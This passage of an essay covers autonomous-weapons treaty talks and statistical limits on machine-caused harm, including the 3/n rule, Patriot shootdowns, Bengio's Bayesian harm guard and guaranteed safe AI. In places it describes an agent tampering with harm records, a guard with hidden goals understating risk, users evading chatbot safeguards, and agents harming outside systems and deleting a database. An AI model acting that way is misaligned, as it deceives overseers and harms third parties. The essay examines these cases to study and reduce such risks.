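The most sensible reading is that users must know roughly how often the weapon will attack something it shouldn't, and how much harm each mistake is likely to do. The convention's 1996 protocol on mines already contains a rule of this kind. At least 90% of anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance, for example by aircraft, must destroy themselves within 30 days. Together with a backup mechanism, this must leave no more than one in 1,000 still working after 120 days. The United States and Russia both accepted that protocol, although nobody can say in advance which mines will fail.

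Knowing a weapon's error rate is not enough. If a weapon hits civilians nine times out of ten, its effects are easy to anticipate, but the user has not limited them. The December clause also referred to the circumstances in which an army uses the weapon, so an error rate measured in a desert would not justify using the weapon in a town.

The drafters also did not specify how precise an estimate must be, beyond using the word "adequately". Statistical testing can narrow an estimate but never makes it exact. One reasonable standard would require the attack to be lawful even at the highest error rate consistent with the evidence. If the tests suggest that the drone misidentifies between 0.1% and 20% of civilian vehicles, the commander should plan for 20%. That rate might be acceptable on an empty plain but would rule out almost any flight near a road.

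According to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the ICRC contrasts unpredictable autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is distinct and predictable. Armies have fired enough bullets to know how often they miss, and a flaw in one rifle does not appear in every other rifle at once, as a flaw in shared software can.

The word "cannot" would also exclude weapons whose effects could be anticipated but whose users never tried. The rule would not cover a commander who left a weapon's test reports unread, so lawyers would have to rely on the ordinary duty to take precautions. The attack on the school in Minab was similar in that someone could have identified the building. The practical measures in the December draft were better on this point because they required that the people responsible for using the weapon, rather than just an engineer at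 the factory, be able to anticipate its effects.

### Predicting a weapon and understanding it

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report by Arthur Holland Michel for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, distinguishes predictability from understandability. Predictability concerns what a system will do, while understandability concerns how well a given person can grasp why it does it. A weapon can have either quality without the other. An engineer may understand a weapon and still be unable to predict what it will do, just as someone can understand how a roulette wheel works without being able to predict where the ball will land.

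Predictability matters more than understanding to the farmers under the drone, but understanding helps a commander judge when past results will stop being a good guide. If engineers know that the software recognises tanks mainly by the heat of their engines, they can warn her that a working tractor may look like one, even if no test included tractors. The September report no longer refers to predictability, but according to in den Bosch it still includes an expectation that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That expectation has some value, but a person can understand a weapon well enough to know that its effects can't be predicted.

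Predictability also allows soldiers to take what Walzer called due care, the steps that spare civilians. A commander who knows about the tractors can keep the drone away at harvest time, while one who doesn't can only take general precautions, such as choosing a smaller area. Under the December clause, an officer could not have made an unpredictable weapon lawful by accepting the blame for it in advance, as in Taddeo and Blanchard's moral gambit. But the clause would have allowed lethal weapons with predictable effects, which Taddeo and Blanchard exclude.

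### Reviewing a weapon that changes

Armies are supposed to discover such problems before they use a weapon. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers might approve the drone for open country and forbid it in towns. They consider how the weapon is normally expected to be used, not every possible misuse. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the results. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

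A review is only useful if the army goes on using the weapon that the reviewers approved. A drone's software may change much more over a few months than a rifle does. Suppose the reviewers approve a drone after tests in which it mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. The enemy then starts to hide its tanks under a new kind of netting, so the developer trains the software to recognise it. But farmers shade their machinery with similar nets, and the drone now mistakes one civilian vehicle in 50 for a tank. Nobody intended this increase in errors, and the approval was based on tests of the earlier software.

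The December draft asked states to review changes that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon selects targets or on its expected effects. This request is reasonable but somewhat circular, because people often can't tell whether a change to learned software is significant until they have tested it. An army could rerun a fixed set of tests after every update and send the weapon back for legal review whenever the results got worse. The tests would have to resemble real conditions to catch the problem with the nets, as Mexico argued on September 2, according to the UN's *6th Meeting* (2026).

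Even this procedure fails for a weapon that learns during its mission, because there is no time to test the weapon between a change and the next attack. An army can't properly review such a weapon unless it limits what the machine may change.

Ireland was disappointed that the September report omitted reviews after modification. The United States said the group had needed more time to agree on when and how such reviews should happen. That explanation is fair because the question is hard, but the December draft could have served as an interim answer.

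### The Red Cross's case for a ban

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and all autonomous weapons that target people, however predictable. The proposed wording covers weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase from the 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel mines.

The main argument is about what a sensor can detect. A tank is a military target by its nature and remains one, but a person can stop being a lawful target within seconds by surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law. It adds that police forces could adopt such weapons and that criminals and armed groups could acquire them.

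For similar reasons, the ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. An army may lawfully attack a civilian bus while it carries troops, but the bus may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time the drone finds it. The restriction would also have ruled out sending a drone to look for petrol stations.

A machine that shoots people might make few mistakes in a place without civilians, such as a fenced and mined border strip, though a soldier there may still try to surrender. A ban on such machines would be much easier to apply than a rule about foresight, because a court could decide whether a weapon's target profile represents a person without estimating an error rate. But the ban might forbid a few lawful and relatively careful uses, and it would not protect the people inside a vehicle, whom a drone can kill without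 classifying them as people.

### What the United States and Russia object to

Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It thinks that such weapons could make war less harmful to civilians and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules and wanted flexibility on human judgement. At the preparatory meeting, the American delegation praised the September report and asked for more work on how existing rules apply.

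Some autonomous weapons may well be able to spare civilians, but a state can know this only if it can predict their effects fairly well, so the argument is a reason to require predictability. The argument that existing law is enough is stronger. If the December clause only restated the law, a treaty would add little, and if it went further, states are entitled to refuse. The best reply is that people disagree about what existing law requires of these weapons, as the argument over "anticipated" illustrates, and armies are already using them.

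Singapore raised the more practical concern that a treaty would do little if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed outside it. The mine ban treaty offers mixed evidence. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet mine production and use fell sharply for years. But five European countries that border Russia recently left the treaty because they feared an attack.

### The decision in Geneva

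Supporters of a treaty had hoped that the convention's review conference in November would authorize negotiations. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The conference ended early on November 21 with a compromise. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an international instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A group of experts has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, Anews reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

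The mandate leaves most of the substance open. The experts could restore the clause on effects that users cannot anticipate, add the ban on targeting people, or do neither. They must also settle how to review modified weapons and how far a machine may change its own mission. If one state blocks the result in 2028, supporters could turn to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto and where 163 states backed a resolution in October calling for negotiations. A treaty made through the Assembly would bind only the states that joined it.

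### "Cannot be transferred to machines"

Under the December draft, states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons, because responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". According to the ICRC, the September report kept the point about accountability. This is plainly correct as a statement of law, since a drone cannot be tried, but it doesn't follow that some person is responsible for everything a drone does. Sparrow also held that the machine cannot be responsible, and that was one of his reasons for thinking that sometimes nobody is responsible.

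The wording is easier to defend if we take it literally, as making people responsible for their decisions and not for every outcome. Leveringhaus similarly holds commanders responsible for the choice to launch. On this reading, the text does not resolve Crootof's hard case.

The December draft also required states to ensure "individual accountability" in line with their existing obligations. This could mean that states must be able to find out who decided what, and act if someone was at fault. The draft supported this reading by requiring states to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. A requirement to punish someone after every disaster would create scapegoats. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability is possible only where people have meaningful control over the weapon. That is true of most blame but not of all accountability, because a state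 can explain and pay for harm that none of its officers could have controlled.

France said that putting accountability into practice still needs work. The limits on the tank-hunting drone would probably help more with this than the sentence about machines, provided that a named officer has to set and sign for them. If the drone flies for three hours because she set the timer wrongly, she is at fault. If it ignores the timer, investigators can turn to the people who built and tested it. If she chose every setting sensibly, everything worked, and the drone still destroyed a tractor, perhaps nobody is to blame. But the farmer's family could at least learn who accepted the risk and how large she thought it was.

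## Calculating an upper limit on machine-caused harm

The officer who sends out a tank-hunting drone can say how large she thought the risk was only if somebody has measured or calculated it. The usual method is to test the machine many times and count the failures. A machine that never fails in testing may still fail in use, but a long series of tests without a failure puts an upper limit on its likely failure rate.

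### What a clean record proves

Let *p* be the chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that still fits a clean record reasonably well, statisticians look for the *p* at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Testers can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, meaning that a machine with a higher rate would have passed all *n* trials less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that the tested machine has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 3/*n*, because that chance also depends on how reliable such machines usually are.

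After 300 clean trials, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. An army that then used the weapon 10,000 times could have 100 failures without contradicting its test results. In general, a clean record is compatible with about three failures in the same number of further trials. Uber's cars had covered their route in Tempe some 50,000 times before one of them killed Elaine Herzberg. Even if every trip had been a fair test of the same software, 50,000 trips without a death would have ruled out only a death rate above about one in 17,000 trips.

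For rare harms, the rule requires an enormous amount of testing. American roads had about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. RAND, an American research institute, calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate that low, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Engineers would also change the software many times in those years, and strictly speaking the count starts again with each version.

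The conditions in which a machine operates can change even if its software doesn't. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that people may start to drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, so a rate measured in the early years might no longer hold. People also attack machines on purpose. OpenAI's staff and outside testers examined one version of ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials resemble later use, but someone looking for a weakness deliberately chooses inputs the testers didn't try.

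### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British fighter and an American one, killing three crew members. Horowitz used the Patriot as an example of a weapon whose failure left nobody personally accountable. The Defense Science Board (2005), an official advisory body that later examined the shootdowns, gave figures that help explain why such errors were likely.

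Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, and the coalition had about 60 Patriot units, so the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such observations, each with a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a shootdown, the expected number of shootdowns would be two, and the chance of at least one would be about 86%. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating an error rate below one in a million would take three million trials without an error, which no army could stage with real aircraft.

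The error rate also depends heavily on what one divides by. Two shootdowns are about one per million observations on these assumptions, and about one per 20,000 flights. But the Patriots fired at only nine enemy ballistic missiles, so friendly aircraft made up two of eleven engagements, the 18% rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable. Planners who want to know how many aircraft they will lose need the rate per flight or observation, while a crew deciding whether to believe an alarm needs the rate per engagement. Quoting only the rate per flight or observation would make the system sound much safer than it seemed to the pilots.

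The battlefield also differed from the one the system's designers had in mind. They had made the system largely automatic, and the army had trained its crews to trust the software, which makes sense under a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied".

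Engineers often reach very low failure rates by combining safeguards. If two safeguards fail independently, each once in 1,000 uses, they will fail together once in a million uses. A crew trained to trust the software is not an independent safeguard. If the software fails once in 1,000 uses and the crew accepts 90% of its mistakes, adding the crew reduces the failure rate only to about one in 1,100. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) argues that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in hidden ways and affect each other too fast for people to step in, and that assigning responsibility does not prevent them. Some accidents may well be inevitable, but people can still influence how many there are.

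The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had found the will and money to fix it. Officials who knew about the exercises and the planned number of flights could have roughly estimated the danger before the war, even though nobody could have known which aircraft the Patriots would hit. They could also have set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, which the board recommended afterwards.

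### A limit for each action

Testing measures how often a machine fails in situations that somebody has tried. But an AI agent may consider an action that nobody has tried, and its operators would like to know the risk before it acts. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guard that assigns probabilities to rival theories about how the world works, updates them as evidence comes in, and calculates how dangerous the action would be if each theory were true.

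They compare this to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the members vote, the one who is right may be outvoted. It is safer to act only if even the most worried member thinks the risk is acceptable. But some members' theories fit the evidence so badly that the committee can ignore them, so the guard needs a rule for deciding which theories to consider.

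Suppose there are three theories about a proposed action.

| Theory | Probability | Risk of harm if it is true | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.0150 |

The average risk is the sum of the last column, about 1.8%. If the operators accept risks of up to 5%, a guard that uses the average will allow the action. A cautious guard that still takes theory C seriously will use C's figure of 30% and refuse.

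The guard ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Theory A always stays. B stays if α is no more than 0.25/0.95, or about 0.26, and C stays if α is no more than 0.05. The limit on the risk is therefore 1% with α at 0.10 and 30% with α at 0.05, so the choice of α can determine whether the action goes ahead.

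The proof gives some guidance on choosing α. If α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk will never exceed the guard's limit. Suppose all three theories started with a probability of one third, and the operators want 99% confidence, so δ is 0.01. Then α must be below about 0.0033, and theory C is still included.

More evidence can make the guard less strict. If α is 0.003 and each new observation is twice as likely under A or B as under C, five such observations reduce C's probability from 5% to about 0.16%. The guard then drops C, the limit falls to 1% and the action can go ahead. In an emergency, however, the operators might not be able to wait for five observations.

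The guarantee holds only if the true theory was on the list from the start. If the danger comes from something no theory includes, the guard's limit can be far too low, however cautious its settings. This is a serious weakness for harm that no human foresaw, but it is partly offset because a theory can be roughly right even if nobody imagined the exact event. For example, the theory that "agents with hacking skills may attack outside companies" would have been enough to raise the estimated risk of OpenAI's test in July, even though it doesn't mention Hugging Face.

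The guard also needs a definition of harm and reliable records of it. While the records are accurate, the theories "harm happened" and "someone recorded harm" fit the evidence equally well. An agent that learns to avoid only recorded harm might tamper with the records. Bengio and colleagues observe that a guard with a low enough α would probably keep both theories, and so could refuse the first attempt to tamper with the records if its definition of harm covers tampering.

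### The price of caution

Bengio and colleagues tested their guards in a simulated game in which an agent chose among ten slot machines for up to 25 turns. Each machine paid a random amount around its own average, which the agent had to estimate from earlier payouts. If a payout exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended. The high payouts the agent sought could therefore also kill it, much as a company's pursuit of profit can conflict with safety.

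Across 10,000 games, the results depended strongly on α. When it was close to zero, the guard rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When it was close to one, the guard seldom intervened and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the cautious guard performed about as well as one that used the average risk, and sometimes its agent died more often and earned less. The experiment therefore shows that caution can reduce rewards more clearly than it supports this particular way of being cautious. It also involved only about a thousand possible theories. A guard for a real agent would have to estimate probabilities over a vast number of theories, and the agent might find actions for which those estimates were wrong.

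Even a guard that used the true theory allowed many deaths when the researchers set its risk limit at 10% per turn. An agent that takes a 10% risk of death 25 times has a 93% chance of dying. As with the army that uses a weapon 200 times, limiting the risk of each action does little to limit the total harm unless somebody also limits the number of actions.

Refusals can cause harm too. If theory A is true, the action in the table has only a 0.1% risk, and refusing it might mean that an ambulance arrives late or a patient doesn't get a drug. The guard's limit covers only the harm that an action would cause, so whoever sets the limit also has to weigh the harm that refusing might cause.

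### Guaranteed safe AI

Bengio also helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which describes a broader family of methods for giving an AI system a numerical safety guarantee instead of relying on tests alone. The paper compares this to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

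A guaranteed safe system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to prove that the system meets the specification, or to calculate an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

For a home robot like the one that broke Anna's hip, the specification could be that the robot never touches a person while moving faster than a slow walk. The world model would include how quickly the robot can brake on different floors. It wouldn't need to predict when Anna gets up at night, because it could assume that someone may step out of any door at any moment. The verifier would check that the robot always slows down enough near doors. If the speed control were separate from the part that learns,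 the proof would hold for any behavior the robot learned, including behavior nobody had thought of.

The method's supporters call that assumption about doors a *sound overapproximation*. The model allows for more possibilities than will occur, so it can be right without being precise. This makes the robot slower, because it will brake beside doors that nobody is about to open.

### If the model is wrong

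Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the real world is too messy for such a calculation. He writes that physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete sets of rules that a program could apply, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers could guarantee that its onboard software followed its design, but not that the spacecraft would land.

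The earlier cases support his worry. Uber's software in Tempe was built on the assumption that pedestrians cross the road only near crossings. An engineer could have written a valid proof that the car was safe under that assumption, but it would not have protected Elaine Herzberg, who crossed elsewhere. Likewise, a verifier that relied on the American target database could have certified that the missiles aimed at the school in Minab would hit a naval facility.

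*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach. Supporters agree that a guarantee applies only to a model, but they think a conservative model can still support useful conclusions about the world. They also want a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches control to a simpler backup system when the two diverge. In Tempe, for instance, a monitor might have detected that an object was moving steadily sideways when the software had predicted that it would stand still or follow the lane. Supporters also point out that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, so it is better to write those assumptions down where others can check them.

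The point about written assumptions is persuasive, but a written assumption can still be false. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of doubt about the model. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that the model shows to be perfectly safe will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n* over *n* steps. With ε at one in 1,000, this is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. A flawless proof can therefore guarantee rather little over a long period. This is a reason to keep verified plans short and check again before continuing, as the paper suggests.

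AI may help more with the proofs than with the models. Steve Omohundro, another contributor to the guaranteed safe AI paper, said in a discussion of Dickson's post that experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a mathematics PhD by 2026. That forecast has held up well. But Dickson's main doubts are about modelling and specification, and a better theorem prover will not detect that a database lists a school as a naval facility.

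### If the definition of harm is wrong

A correct world model does not help if the specification omits the harm that occurs. Someone in the same discussion pointed out that a programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but that it is much harder to prove that the program never sends a series of innocent-looking messages that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. The second proof would have to cover every way the rest of the internet might break.

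The best answer is to choose a narrower specification. A proof that the test environment had no way out would have been enough to protect Hugging Face. It would also have been easier than proving that OpenAI's agents could not harm anyone, because OpenAI controlled the environment. Omohundro similarly argues that engineers can design software to be verifiable instead of trying to verify whatever already exists.

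Biology is a harder test. Supporters have suggested machines that make DNA but provably can't make dangerous sequences. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that such a proof would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Supporters reply that they could prove a virus can't infect people without simulating a whole human body, by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. Requiring this proof would also block some useful gene therapies, which are designed to enter cells.

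The reply reduces the problem, but a definition can still miss something. A virus that destroys wheat would pass the test for human infection and could still cause a famine. People could add crops to the specification, then livestock, then bees, but they would have to think of each one. The defenders accept that their approach has limits, and recommend it for fields with solid science, such as running an electricity grid, but not for chatbots, where almost anything can come up in conversation.

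### Results from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers argue that no guard can be perfect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) concludes that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI system. It adds that if the filter is as capable as the system it guards, there is little reason to use the untrusted system. This second point seems weaker, because a program that only makes predictions may not be able to do the agent's work.

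Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, conclude more broadly that no method can predict, for every agent that can run programs, whether it is dangerous. They imagine an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is dangerous requires knowing whether the first program will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can answer that question for every program. If memory and running time are limited, a checker can always find the answer in principle, but the work may take far too long.

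The proof rules out a checker that is right about every possible agent, but an upper limit on harm doesn't need one. A guard can refuse any program it can't analyze, though it will then refuse some harmless ones. Franco and Gershenson's result therefore also shows that safety requires giving up some useful actions, but it doesn't show how many. Their finding that agents can be safe alone and unsafe together is more worrying in practice, since OpenAI's agents reached milestones as a group that none could have reached alone. Approving one agent therefore shouldn't count as approving 1,200 of them.

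Narrow guarantees look more achievable. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) favours fixed rules outside the language model, because training a model to behave well only makes violations less likely. A rule that no agent may delete a storage volume without a person's approval could have saved PocketOS's database, whatever the agent decided to do. The paper notes that it is unclear how many of companies' actual requirements such rules can cover.

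Progress on world models is more mixed. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which systems learned models with a measurable error that a verifier could take into account. But *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a model safe to use, because errors can also enter through its memory, its planning or the way it learns from feedback.

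The most ambitious recent result comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio helps lead. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) ask whether the guard itself might be dangerous, because a guard with hidden goals could approve harmful actions by understating their risk. Their design trains a predictor only to explain a fixed set of data, and never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers. The predictor also learns to distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true", so that it can learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims.

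One proof shows that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause the kind of harm in question, a predictor would have to understate the risk in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible predictors do this, and nothing in the training favours them. As a crude illustration, if a disaster required 20 wrong answers and each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong in the necessary way, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10^20. The crucial assumption is that nothing pushes the answers in the same direction. If a flaw in the training data did, the chance could be vastly higher.

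LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It excludes deliberate misuse and one-off honest mistakes, and it measures safety against what someone could reasonably conclude from the available data, not against the truth. The result therefore covers a guard that deceives people, but not one that lacks the same information they lack. If everyone's data listed the school in Minab as a military building, an honest predictor might well classify it that way too.

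### Choosing the acceptable risk

Whichever of these methods is used, people must decide how much risk is acceptable. A verifier can calculate that a drone has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of attacking a civilian vehicle, but not whether that is low enough. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally make such choices through collective deliberation. For example, a public body could specify how many accidents a year it will tolerate at each level of severity, with a much lower limit for those that kill hundreds of people. Developers would have to state the assumptions behind their calculations, and regulators could challenge them.

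People who accept a stated limit on harm can be held accountable for that risk even if nobody foresaw the event. Suppose a general approves a drone on the basis that it will attack a civilian vehicle on no more than one flight in 10,000. If it attacks one in 2,000 flights, the limit may still be correct, because a rate of one in 10,000 gives an 18% chance of at least one such attack over that many flights. The general can't reasonably claim that the attack was unthinkable, since she accepted that some would happen. She has to explain why the missions were worth that risk, and why she didn't choose a safer drone.

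Three such attacks in 2,000 flights would need a different explanation. At the stated rate, the chance of three or more would be only about one in 900 if the flights were independent. Either the limit was wrong or the army used the drone in conditions it didn't cover. Investigators can then question the people who did the tests, wrote the model or sent the drone somewhere new. They don't have to show that anyone expected any of the attacks, though they would need to show carelessness before blaming someone. This makes a limit that others can check against the record more useful than a promise that a weapon is "reliable", which is hard to prove false.

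This differs from Taddeo and Blanchard's moral gambit, in which an officer accepts blame for outcomes that she can't predict. The general answers for knowingly accepting a specific limit on the rate of harm. Like the health officials who approve a vaccine, she isn't guilty of every harm within the limit. But if one attack in 10,000 flights was far too many for what the army gained, she deserves blame for accepting that rate even if no attack ever happens.

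Officials can also hide responsibility through their choice of limit. They can pick the denominator that makes the rate of harm look lowest, as the Patriot figures illustrate, or set a limit per flight and then order ten times as many flights. They can also leave some harms out of the definition. Franco and Gershenson note that Alice may call a program safe because it doesn't harm her, even though it harms Bob. If the army defines harm as losses among its own troops, a drone can stay well within its limit while killing villagers. The people who live under the flight path should therefore have some say in the definition and the limit, or at least have someone independent to speak for them, though this is hard to arrange in a war.

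A limit can also suggest more precision than the evidence supports. For a new weapon in a new place, the plausible range might run from one attack in 100,000 flights to one in 50, and an official under pressure will be tempted to report only the middle. She should answer for concealing the uncertainty if she does, in addition to any harm she is already accountable for. Reporting the whole range would at least let people see that she accepted the possibility of one in 50 when she approved the flights.
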